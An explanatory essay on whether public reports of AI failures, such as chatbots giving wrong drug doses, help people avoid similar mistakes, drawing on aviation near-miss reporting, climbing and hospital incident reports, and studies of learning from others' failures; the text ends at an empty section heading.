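# Do Public Reports of AI Failures Teach People to Avoid Them?

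## What is a public failure report, and what would count as learning from one?

A public failure report is any account of an AI error that people who weren't involved can read. Newspapers print such accounts, judges write them into rulings, volunteers collect them in databases, and companies sometimes publish their own. Many people who circulate these reports hope for vicarious learning, in which someone avoids a mistake by learning from what happened to someone else. Finding out whether this happens with AI requires fixed definitions, because researchers and regulators use the same few words to mean different things.

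In an invented example, a man with a bad back asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller he can take with his other tablets, and the chatbot recommends twice the safe daily dose. He goes to buy a week's supply and mentions the dose to the pharmacist, who stops him. Nobody is harmed. That evening he posts a screenshot, a local paper reports the story, and by the weekend thousands of strangers have read about it.

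Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe a sequence of four stages that fits this case. The first is a hazard, a condition in a system that enables it to cause harm. Here the hazard is the chatbot's tendency to give wrong doses in a confident tone, and it exists even if nobody asks about medicines. Once the chatbot is open to people who do ask, the hazard becomes a "situation", which Wei and Heim describe as an incident waiting to happen. The scene at the counter is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or because someone caught it. If the man had already had the tablets at home and damaged his liver, that would have been a harm event. Wei and Heim count both near misses and harm events as incidents, and they define harm broadly to include psychological injury, damage to property or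 the environment, and violations of rights.

Definitions of "incident" differ. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit cases, accepts "near harm", so it could include the painkiller story as an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, reserves the word for actual harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, whereas Wei and Heim use it for a standing condition. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report only "serious incidents". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition rests mainly on harm that has already happened, so the pharmacist's catch would fall outside it. From here on, "hazard" means the standing condition, and "incident" covers near misses as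 well as harm.

Leaving out near misses would lose most of the material. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and under 1 per cent did major harm. In a 2025 California Board of Pharmacy report on ordinary medication errors, 9,031 events, or 93.6 per cent, caused the patient no harm. Aviation has collected near-miss reports from its own staff since the 1970s. AI has no widely adopted equivalent, according to Sidhu and colleagues, so most catches like the pharmacist's are probably never reported outside the pharmacy.

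### How a failure reaches strangers

The man's screenshot is a social media post, which is fast and first-hand but unchecked. The news story adds a reporter, who may have called the pharmacist, and an editor, who thought the story worth printing. A court ruling comes much later but contains findings of fact and says who was responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for misleading information from its website chatbot, and in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US court held lawyers responsible for filing invented citations. A database entry reduces an event to a summary and category labels. The OECD's monitor builds its entries from news articles, so it misses events that the press doesn't cover.

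Organisations with technical knowledge produce two further forms of report. A post-mortem is an organisation's written account of a failure, its causes and what was changed afterwards. The organisation can look inside the system, which journalists cannot, but it also has a reputation to protect. A safety bulletin warns a profession or the public about a hazard, sometimes before any incident has occurred. A recent example is ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, asked a chatbot whether surgical staff could place a return electrode, part of the equipment for cutting tissue with electric current, over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot approved the placement, which risks burning the patient. ECRI asked the question itself and no patient was involved, so this is a report of a hazard, not an incident. Chatbots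 came first on ECRI's list, but the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* notes that the ranking is by urgency, which need not match the frequency or severity of incidents.

The line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a chat window is a warning, not a failure report, because it doesn't describe an event. Much of the experimental work tests warnings, so its results apply to failure reports only by analogy.

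### Five steps from a report to fewer errors

Wei and Heim treat reporting as the first stage of safety learning, followed by investigation, analysis and changes in practice. Sidhu and colleagues say more bluntly that collecting information about incidents does not in itself enable anyone to learn. Five steps are needed for the story to protect a stranger who might one day ask a chatbot about painkillers, and each step has its own measure.

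1. The person meets the report. Audience figures give a rough idea; asking a sample of people whether they have come across the story gives a better one.
2. The person remembers it. A recall test measures this, preferably some weeks later.
3. The person believes that the hazard applies to them. A belief question measures this, such as "How likely is it that the chatbot you use would give you a wrong dose?"
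4. The person changes what they do. Observation measures this, for example a log showing whether they opened a second source before acting.
5. The error becomes rarer. The error rate measures this: the number of errors divided by the number of occasions on which the error could have occurred.

A study can find success at one step without showing success at the next. Page views, for example, do not show that anyone read to the end. Readers may also remember the wrong part of the story. They may recall that a man nearly poisoned himself, and even which company made the chatbot, without learning that chatbots get drug doses wrong. Protection comes from hazard awareness, which means knowing that a danger exists and recognising the situations in which it arises. A good test of the second step would therefore present a new case, such as a parent asking a chatbot about cough syrup, and check whether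 the reader spots the same danger.

Learning about a chatbot's risks can make people trust it less without making them more confident about when to use it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 500 American adults, with hypotheses registered in advance. In it, 384 people read cards describing risks of chatbots, each with a sample health conversation and an explanation of why the chatbot's reply might be inappropriate. The other 116 saw only the standard disclaimer. Trust in chatbots for health information averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale among the card readers and 3.13 in the comparison group, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. But the card readers were no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions (3.85 against 3.97, a difference that chance could easily explain). Confidence doesn't measure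 ability, though, and someone who has just learned how a tool fails may be right to feel less sure. The session took only 24 minutes on average, with five sample chatbot conversations between the cards and the final questions, so the experiment doesn't show what anyone remembered a month later.

The literature gives most reason to doubt that a change in belief leads to a change in conduct. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people deal with hallucinations, the false content that an AI system presents as fact. It separates being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it, and stresses that people can do any of these without the others. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a message designed to lower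 trust in AI-generated information. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, general trust fell, but specific false claims from an AI still influenced people's reasoning. The review also describes an experiment in which Liu and colleagues (2026) planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's answers and logged what 77 people did with them. Among those who relied on the chatbot more heavily, the logs showed people hesitating over a false statement and then accepting it.

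Even a real change in behavior may leave the error rate unchanged. Blanchard and colleagues therefore distinguish attempted from successful checking. A reader of the painkiller story might decide never to rely on a single chatbot for doses, ask a second, and get the same wrong number. Or the people who took the story seriously may be the cautious ones, who would have asked a pharmacist anyway.

Errors can also become rarer without anyone learning from a report. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023) of American state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 per cent on average. That is a result at the fifth step, but Wei and Heim suggest the cause was deterrence, since firms may have dropped unsafe practices to avoid having to report a breach.

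### Three audiences

What counts as learning depends on who reads the report. Ordinary chatbot users mostly cannot judge a drug dose. As Zhou and colleagues observe, the useful decision for them may be whether to bring a question to a chatbot at all. Professionals who use AI, such as pharmacists, doctors and lawyers, have the training to check an answer and usually a duty to do so. For them, learning means adopting a check that they keep doing even when they are busy. Developers can remove the hazard at its source. If the company behind the chatbot reads the painkiller story, finds the fault and fixes it, every user is safer, including those who never heard of the case. For developers, the third step is to ask whether their own model has the same fault, and a change in conduct means changing the product and testing that the change worked.

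Writers often quote evidence about one audience as if it held for another. For example, Wei and Heim say that incident databases can raise awareness of AI risks, citing Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), who worked with students in a classroom. When a teacher assigns students a database to read, the first step has been done for them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites two survey results to show that people rarely check what chatbots tell them. Fewer than one in three users verify AI-generated content, and 66 per cent of employees trust it without checking. Both may well be true, but the first comes from a survey of users in general and the second from a survey about work, where a colleague or an editor may catch the mistake later. Advice can also overlook differences between audiences. ECRI tells both patients and clinicians to verify a chatbot's information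 with a knowledgeable source. The man with the bad back can ask a pharmacist, but it is less obvious whom the pharmacist should ask.

### What measurable learning requires

Suppose the painkiller story runs in March, and by September fewer people are arriving at pharmacies with dangerous doses in mind. The story may have taught them, but the developer may also have released a better model in June, users may have switched to a different chatbot, or pharmacists may have tired of recording such cases. Ruling out these other explanations takes a comparison group. Ideally, the researcher randomly assigns half the participants to read the story and half to read something else, then compares what they do afterwards. Researchers can't randomly assign who sees a national news story, so the next best method is a before-and-after comparison, with enough earlier figures to show the existing trend and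 preferably a similar group that the report did not reach. Simple before-and-after comparisons are weaker for AI than for ladders or lawnmowers because AI products change every few months.

The evidence also has to include observed behavior. Survey answers about whether people check AI output depend on memory, on what each person means by checking, and on how careful they want to appear. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots should signal doubt, used a better method, recording checking through both participants' own accounts and logs of what they did on screen. It also measured checking separately from agreement with the AI. The design that produced more agreement was not the one that most discouraged checking, so a researcher who measured only agreement would have misjudged how much people verified.

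The number of recorded failures can rise while the failure rate falls. Suppose pharmacists record 40 dangerous doses in a year when people ask chatbots 10,000 questions about medicines, and 60 the next year, when people ask 30,000. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent, so a headline about rising AI errors would wrongly suggest that the risk had grown.

Real figures for the number of errors and the number of occasions are much harder to find. For the number of errors, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes under-reporting as systemic and treats database totals as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Publicity alone can raise a total, because people who have read about a failure are more willing to report the next one. Sidhu and colleagues note a more basic problem: nobody has settled whether the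 same failure, repeated across many users, is one incident or many. Official forms can also mislead. Six of the California pharmacy reports carried the code for a patient's death, but none of the attached accounts described one. For the number of occasions, ECRI repeats an OpenAI figure that more than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information. The figure indicates the scale of use, but not how many of those people asked about a dose.

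A falling error rate can mislead, because people may simply have stopped using the tool. Overgeneralisation, which means applying the lesson of one failure to systems or tasks where it does not hold, also prevents errors, but it leads people to reject a good deal of sound help. The better target is calibrated reliance, which means trusting a system where it is reliable and checking it where it is not. To measure this, a study has to count the correct answers people rejected as well as the wrong ones they accepted. In an experiment reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, Bo and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of curbing over-reliance on a chatbot, including a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, with 400 people. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some of the tests, but in general none made people better at telling which advice to take.

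## How do near-miss reporting systems carry a lesson from one person to many?

The best-known system for sharing near misses grew out of a near miss that only one airline's pilots were warned about. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood the clearance in the same way on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for getting one airline's warning to another airline's pilots.

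The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to fill that gap. The space agency NASA runs it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, pays for it. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports.

### What happens to a report

Anyone may file a report, though most come from people at work. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695, general-aviation pilots 1,418 and flight attendants 1,302. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent about 250 each.

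In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official who used to fly light aircraft around California, describes filing a near-miss report. Another radio call had drowned out the part of a controller's message that distinguishes "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Accascina took the message as permission and flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. No harm came of it, but the same garbled phrase could have misled another pilot with worse results.

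Accascina had broken a rule, and filing gave some protection. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator may still find that a violation took place, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person lacks the competence to hold the licence.
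- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA also promises not to use the report itself as evidence, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. How much filing depends on these protections is an old question, which Eisenbraun raised in the subtitle of *The Aviation Safety Reporting System: Is "Immunity" the Vital Provision?* The protections certainly affect what gets reported, because they give a pilot who has just strayed into the wrong airspace a personal reason to write to NASA that week, but not a pilot who merely noticed a confusing sign.

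The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and soon handed the reports to NASA. The FAA's explanation was that people would not trust a programme run by the body that punishes them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). Wei and Heim found the same conflict when they compared reporting in nine industries. A system can in theory serve both learning and accountability, but few do, because the threat of a fine deters the people whose reports the system needs. The FAA is still adding protections for voluntary reports. In October 2026, it exempted safety information that companies volunteer to a separate government-industry partnership from most freedom-of-information requests, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026). The exemption does not cover reckless conduct or suspected crimes, and the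 FAA may still publish findings with the identities removed.

At NASA, two analysts, drawn from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names left in. For other reports, an analyst may call the reporter to clear up a detail. NASA then stamps the strip of the form that holds the reporter's name and address and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. After that, nobody can call the reporter with new questions. Analysts also remove anything else that could identify someone, combine multiple reports of the same event into one record, and destroy the originals. The FAA says that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA.

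NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with figures to the end of 2023, traces one case from the initial report to the FAA's response. Someone reported a problem with how charts showed the holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped loop that aircraft fly while they wait, at a radio beacon called Gipper. By design, the published account omits who reported it and whether they had flown the pattern or only looked at it. NASA's analysts thought the problem serious enough for a "For Your Information" notice, the less urgent of their two kinds of written alert. An FAA official confirmed that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the pattern. A pilot could have turned one way while the controller expected the other. The FAA office was informing the Chicago control centre and expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October 2023. NASA published the reply, so outsiders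 can read about both the fault and the planned correction.

Correcting the chart protects other pilots even if they never hear of the report. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts in fifty years, roughly one for every 280 reports. It cannot order anyone to act on them, so the recipient has to look into the allegation and decide what to do. Responses vary. After a notice about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport replied that the area met standards but that it would enlarge and move a painted "X" anyway. At Charlotte, the airport found that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong instructions, and it began working with its controllers to address the problem. NASA chose these cases as examples of success, so they don't show how often an alert leads to a change. The same is true of the letters of thanks that NASA printed in its newsletter in 2006, including one from a tower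 manager who had found an alert "very useful in determining corrective action".

Since 1979, the newsletter, CALLBACK, has printed excerpts from reports each month for the people who face the hazard, usually around a theme such as icing or time pressure. Some issues, such as NASA's *What Would You Have Done?* (2026), stop each story when the crew had to decide and invite readers to choose a course of action. This is closer to the recall test described earlier than a news story is, because readers have to recognise the danger before anyone names it. NASA says CALLBACK gets over 1.5 million reads a year, though its briefing counted about 742,000 views and 33,200 email subscribers in 2023. These figures don't show whether readers fly differently.

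The third outlet is a public database, which users have searched more than 420,000 times since 2006. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20 per cent of reports enter it, and NASA describes these as the most engaging and pertinent ones. Because the reports are selected, researchers can use the database to study how a misunderstanding unfolds, but not to estimate how common it is.

### Climbers, who have nobody to send an alert to

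A climber on a remote cliff has no control tower or chart office to apply a lesson for them, so they have to learn it and apply it themselves. The American Alpine Club has worked on this assumption since 1948 in its yearly volume *Accidents in North American Climbing*, which had a slightly different title for most of its history. The editors gather accounts from park rangers, rescue teams and the climbers involved. A typical entry describes what happened, then identifies the decisions that mattered and suggests what the party could have done instead.

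In a familiar climbing accident, a climber's partner lowers them on a rope that is too short, the loose end slips through the partner's belay device, and the climber falls. The usual advice is to tie a knot in that end before starting, which takes a few seconds, costs nothing, and works on any cliff. Few AI failure stories come with advice as good. "Check the answer," for example, doesn't specify how to check it or against what.

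The volume contains some close calls, but most entries are serious accidents, because those are the ones that bring out a rescue team. Climbers who report their own mistakes to help others get nothing like immunity, and strangers sometimes scorn them. The series is also hard to use as evidence of learning, because nobody counts the climbs on which somebody followed the advice and tied a knot in the end of the rope. Climbers still fall off the ends of ropes, which might mean that the advice hasn't reached them, or only that far more people climb now than in 1948.

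### Hospitals, where the reports piled up

Medicine openly borrowed near-miss reporting from aviation. After the US Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (1999) drew attention to deaths from medical error, hospitals and health services built or expanded systems for staff to report mistakes and near misses. By the late 2010s, England's national system was receiving about two million reports a year, many times more than ASRS received.

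Critics soon questioned the purpose of collecting so many reports. In *Patient safety incident reporting*, Mitchell and colleagues (2016) interviewed eleven international experts, who complained that hospitals processed reports poorly, doctors seldom took part, and too little visible action followed. People who never hear back about a report have good reason not to file another. Carl Macrae (2016), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argued that healthcare had copied the wrong part of aviation's approach. Hospitals encouraged staff to report everything and treated a high count as an achievement, while airlines' safety staff were more interested in unusual reports that could start an investigation.

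Even large numbers of reports leave out most of the harm. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared hospital records with incident reports and estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff had not thought of most of the missing events as something to report.

Defenders of reporting can answer that this last criticism matters less than it seems, because a system meant for learning needs only the informative reports, and a hospital that wants a rate can review a sample of patient records instead. In *Feedback from incident reporting*, Benn and colleagues (2009) treated the silence after filing as a fault that better design could fix, and described several kinds of feedback, from a simple acknowledgement to the reporter to a change in how the ward works. Macrae's complaint is likewise about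 what hospitals do with reports, not whether staff should write them. These replies are reasonable, but they imply that collecting reports achieves little on its own.

Medication bulletins work better when they lead hospitals to remove a hazard, because that protects even staff who haven't read them. In 1998 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued its first Sentinel Event Alert, about concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop the heart if injected undiluted. The commission had reviewed ten deaths involving the drug, and in most of them staff had given the concentrate directly, usually after mistaking it for something else. The alert's main advice was to take the concentrate off the wards, rather than to have nurses read labels more carefully.

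### Do the reports prevent accidents?

On the fiftieth anniversary of ASRS, NASA wrote that the accidents the system has prevented are "unknowable". NASA does claim that ASRS contributed to several reforms: training crews to work as a team, the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule against non-essential talk and tasks during critical phases of flight, and the system that warns airliners of a coming collision. These reforms are better evidence than readership figures because they changed what crews do and what equipment aircraft carry. But each reform also had other causes. The sterile cockpit rule, for example, owed a good deal to a 1974 crash at Charlotte, after which investigators criticised the pilots for chatting about politics and used cars during the approach.

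The TWA crash led to ASRS, but it also led the FAA to require airliners to carry an alarm that sounds when the plane is too close to the ground. Fewer airliners flew into mountains in the following decades, but engines, radar, weather forecasts and simulators were also improving, and no country ran a trial in which only half its airlines could report near misses. I would be surprised if the reports had not helped, but we cannot tell how much from the accident record alone.

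The number of reports can't give an error rate either, because it also depends on how much flying there is and how willing people are to report. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000, but flying has not become 25 times as dangerous. Filing has become easier, and some airlines now forward their internal reports automatically. The yearly total fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet.

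Bird strikes are easier to count than misheard clearances because they often leave a dent or a carcass. Wei and Heim cite an estimate by Dolbeer (2015) that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Even a good count can hide a change in severity. *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the total number of American runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway, fell slightly that year while the most serious ones rose by 44 per cent.

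### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters there and had failed to act on it in time. The collision is strong recent evidence that reports alone don't prevent accidents, because it happened in the country with the most admired reporting system.

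Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress figures on close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. Pilots had filed 85 reports through one airline reporting programme from February 2020 to October 2024, or about 18 a year. ASRS and other systems held more. Automated tracking showed that helicopters and airplanes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other far more often, 390 times a month. Many of those encounters probably seemed routine to the crews, but helicopters on two of the local routes came within 500 feet of an airliner 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. According to Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the Army's own safety system contained no record of near misses in the area.

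Existing reports were held up at several points. An FAA tool flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers, who were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near midair collision. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* quotes Price, who led the board's work on safety data, as saying "The pattern was missed." Price also said that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. Control tower staff did use reports to identify a danger spot where the aircraft later collided, but when they proposed changes to the helicopter charts, they met resistance higher up in the FAA.

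Most of the helicopter operators, who could have changed how they flew, didn't know there was a problem. An airliner's collision-warning system can react to a helicopter that has no such system, and then only the airliner's crew gets the warning. When one operator learned that its helicopters had been setting off these warnings, it changed its standard procedures. This is limited but direct evidence that a professional organisation will act on a report about its own conduct. Homendy gives no figures showing whether the operator's helicopters set off fewer warnings afterwards. Daleo (2026) reports in *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* that a National Academies review found hazardous gaps persisting almost two years after the crash.

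### Could AI have a system like this?

Kris Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed a near-miss reporting system for AI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023. Developers, designers and companies that deploy AI would have incentives to report near misses to a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system modelled on aviation's. Shrishak objects that existing catalogues of AI incidents draw mainly on the media, whose stories tend to appear after the harm. A near-miss report can also explain how somebody prevented the harm, which is what another organisation would most want to copy.

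Shrishak also claims that cataloguing media reports does not prevent incidents. That claim about effects needs its own evidence. A news story can warn a lawyer or a patient who will never see a confidential database. The narrower claim, that such stories lack the information an engineer needs, is better supported. Wei and Heim likewise find that public AI incident databases often lack what is needed for safety learning and have little support from industry. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. Wei and Heim studied nine industries, and in eight of them reporting did not depend on independent databases alone.

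Immunity is harder to transfer to AI. ASRS protects people who could lose a licence over an honest mistake, but an AI company is a different kind of reporter, and an ordinary chatbot user has no licence to lose. Accascina's article, a response to a 2026 industry proposal for sharing AI security findings, recommends a system that keeps "reports confidential, lessons public". In a comment on the article, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers or voters would offer AI providers the same immunity. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray whether or not its pilot reports it, while outsiders often learn of a failure inside an AI company only if the company tells them. Accascina replied that a common record would still be better than none.

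The table compares these systems with a widely shared AI failure story. The last column describes the usual case, though a good court ruling or company post-mortem can do better.

| | ASRS | American Alpine Club reports | Hospital reports and medication bulletins | Widely shared AI failure story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Mostly pilots and other aviation staff | Climbers, rangers and rescuers, through editors | Hospital staff; safety bodies write the bulletins | Users, journalists and courts |
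| **Near misses** | Yes, the core of the system | Some, but mostly accidents | Yes, though staff leave many events unreported | Sometimes, if the story is striking |
| **Cause** | The reporter's account, sometimes with a follow-up call; no full investigation | The editors' analysis | Varies; serious events get the most scrutiny | Seldom explained beyond "the AI got it wrong" |
| **Recommended action** | Alerts ask an authority to evaluate the hazard; CALLBACK offers lessons | Usually, and often a specific technique | Bulletins usually; individual reports often lead to no visible action | Rarely more than "check the answer" |
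| **People at risk** | CALLBACK reaches many pilots; alerts reach those who can remove the hazard | Members and other climbers who seek it out | Bulletins reach hospitals; staff who file often hear nothing back | A large audience, which may not include the people about to make the same mistake |

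## Do people become safer by learning of other people's failures?

NASA can count the people who read its safety newsletter, but not the mistakes they avoid as a result. Researchers in other fields have come closer to measuring this effect. They have tracked surgeons' results as colleagues lost patients, trained firefighters on stories of fires that commanders handled badly, asked computer users what they learned from stories about security, and tested how people react to a near miss. Although none of these studies involves AI, they test whether people learn from other people's experience and give some idea of what makes a story useful to others.

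### Heart surgeons and their colleagues' patients

In an ordinary coronary bypass, the surgeon stops the heart, sews in a vessel to carry blood around a blockage, and starts the heart again. In the late 1990s, surgeons began to operate on a beating heart, which avoids the risks of stopping it but takes more dexterity, and even experienced surgeons had to learn the technique. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts through 6,516 beating-heart operations between October 1999 and September 2009.

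They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, as about 3 per cent did. For each operation, they counted how many earlier patients had been saved and lost by the surgeon, and how many by other surgeons at the same hospital. They tested whether these four totals predicted the next patient's death, adjusting for the patient's age and illnesses, the date, and lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals. So the study measures the error rate itself, the last of the five steps described earlier.

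The table's second column converts the paper's coefficients into odds, and the third shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, which is a typical difference between a low and a medium total. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the true effect were zero.

| Earlier event | Change in the odds that the surgeon's next patient dies, per event | Surgeon's results after a one-standard-deviation rise | p-value |
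|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon loses a patient | Up 19% | 76% worse | Below 0.05 |
| Surgeon saves a patient | Down 0.7% | 46% better | Below 0.05 |
| Colleague loses a patient | Down 3.5% | 37.5% better | Below 0.10 |
| Colleague saves a patient | Almost none | No detectable change | Above 0.10 |

Surgeons did worse after losing their own patients and better after their colleagues lost patients. Only the second result concerns learning from other people's failures, and it is less certain than the first. For a patient with a 3 per cent risk of dying, each earlier death among the colleagues' patients was associated with a fall in risk to about 2.9 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 7 per cent fall in the odds to a 0.3 per cent rise, so the data don't quite rule out no effect. The difference between learning from colleagues' failures and from their successes is about as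 uncertain (p = 0.08).

A further analysis gives less reason to hope that stories of failure will help people before they make the mistake themselves. KC and colleagues tested whether the effect of colleagues' failures depended on how many patients the surgeon had personally lost. For surgeons who had lost none, colleagues' failures made no detectable difference. By the paper's figures, the benefit starts only after a surgeon has lost two patients, and it grows with further losses. KC and colleagues take this to mean that other people's failures help surgeons learn from their own. It could also mean that surgeons pay little attention to a colleague's bad outcome until they have had a few of their own.

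### Why might someone else's failure teach more?

KC and colleagues explain their results with attribution theory, which concerns how people decide what caused an event. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on the people themselves. In one classic experiment, researchers randomly assigned basketball players to a well-lit or a badly lit court, and observers judged the players on the badly lit court to be less capable.

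A surgeon who loses a patient may therefore blame bad luck or the patient's frailty and change nothing. The surgeon's colleagues are more likely to think the surgeon did something wrong, which gives them a mistake to look for and avoid. If the theory is right, this unfair judgment is part of the reason they learn from the death.

But blame could just as easily stop people from learning. Someone who reads about the man with the painkillers and decides he was a fool to ask a chatbot may conclude that sensible people have nothing to worry about. The surgical data can't show which reaction is more common, because they record operations and deaths but not what surgeons thought, or even whether they knew about each other's patients.

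Other explanations also fit the figures. A hospital that loses several patients may improve its equipment or aftercare. Surgeons who hear about a death may start sending harder cases for the ordinary operation, which would improve their record with the new technique without making them better at it. That would still be useful learning, since knowing when not to use a technique is part of using it well. Some of the surgeons who did worse after their own failures may already have been getting worse. The researchers checked whether surgeons with more failures were operating on sicker patients and found no sign of it, but they acknowledge that they couldn't rule out changes their data didn't record.

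Harvard later concluded that Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers behind the surgical study, had committed research misconduct in other papers. Gino denies this. The Many Co-Authors project invited all 143 of her co-authors to explain where the data in their joint papers came from, and it publishes their answers without vetting them.

### The same lesson, told as a failure or a success

In an experiment, researchers can control what people hear, which nobody could do with the surgeons. *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance* (Joung, Hesketh and Neal, 2006) reports an experiment with 59 experienced firefighters who were training to take command at fires. They all studied the same incidents, based on real events, but the commander made errors with severe consequences in one group's version and no errors in the other's.

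The firefighters then worked on a new problem. Those who had read about errors were better at identifying what was wrong and chose more suitable actions, according to the summary in *Learning from others' failures* (Bledow, Carette and colleagues, 2017). Joung and colleagues claim only "some support" for the idea that other people's errors teach more than their successes. That caution is sensible, because an experiment with about 30 people in each group can reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation or more.

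Bledow and colleagues ran a similar comparison in management training. In one of their stories, an entrepreneur wants to sell unusual coffees near a university. In the success version, the entrepreneur pays for market research, learns that students won't pay extra for such drinks, and opens a thriving shop in the city centre instead. In the failure version, the entrepreneur skips the research, opens near the university and has to close within months. Both versions teach people to research the market first. People who heard failure stories thought harder about the content and used it more in a later task, especially if they already saw failure as a chance to learn.

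Bledow and colleagues' explanation is that bad events hold people's attention better than good ones. Unlike attribution theory, this doesn't require the audience to blame anyone. The difference could matter for AI failures, because a reader can blame the chatbot instead of the person who trusted it. What attribution theory predicts in that case is unclear, but a frightening outcome should hold attention whichever one the reader blames.

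These experiments compare two ways of telling a story, so they can't show how much hearing a story helps compared with hearing none. The participants were also in training and expected to learn something. Someone scrolling past a headline has much less reason to work out how it applies to them.

### What computer users take from stories

Rader, Wash and Brooks (2012), in *Stories as Informal Lessons About Security*, studied people who weren't in any training. They surveyed 301 students about computer security stories they had heard, such as one about a cousin who opened an attachment and lost everything on the laptop. Most had learned a lesson from such a story, usually one told by family or friends. They reported that the stories had affected how they thought about security and what they later did. Many had also retold the story, so several people could learn from one incident.

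Students are an unusual group, but ten years later Pfeffer, Mai and colleagues (2022) repeated the survey with 299 people of more varied ages and education. *Replication* confirmed many of the original findings, though it wasn't fully independent because Rader worked on both studies. It also found that younger and more educated people were less likely to report that a story had changed their thinking, a difference that the student sample could hardly have shown. The survey doesn't establish why. These people may have already known the lesson, or thought it applied to others.

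Both surveys have the weaknesses of self-report described earlier. The stories people still remember also probably made an impression on them, and the surveys don't include the dozens they heard and forgot. The replication makes the answers more likely to be typical, but no more accurate as a record of behavior.

*Do Stories Help People Adopt Two-factor Authentication* (Fennell and Wash, 2019) tested whether stories could persuade people to turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to a password. Each of its three studies used a different type of story. Overall, the stories made people more willing to turn on two-factor authentication, but the researchers couldn't work out which feature of the stories was responsible. Greater willingness also doesn't necessarily mean that people will turn it on.

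### Two ways to read a near miss

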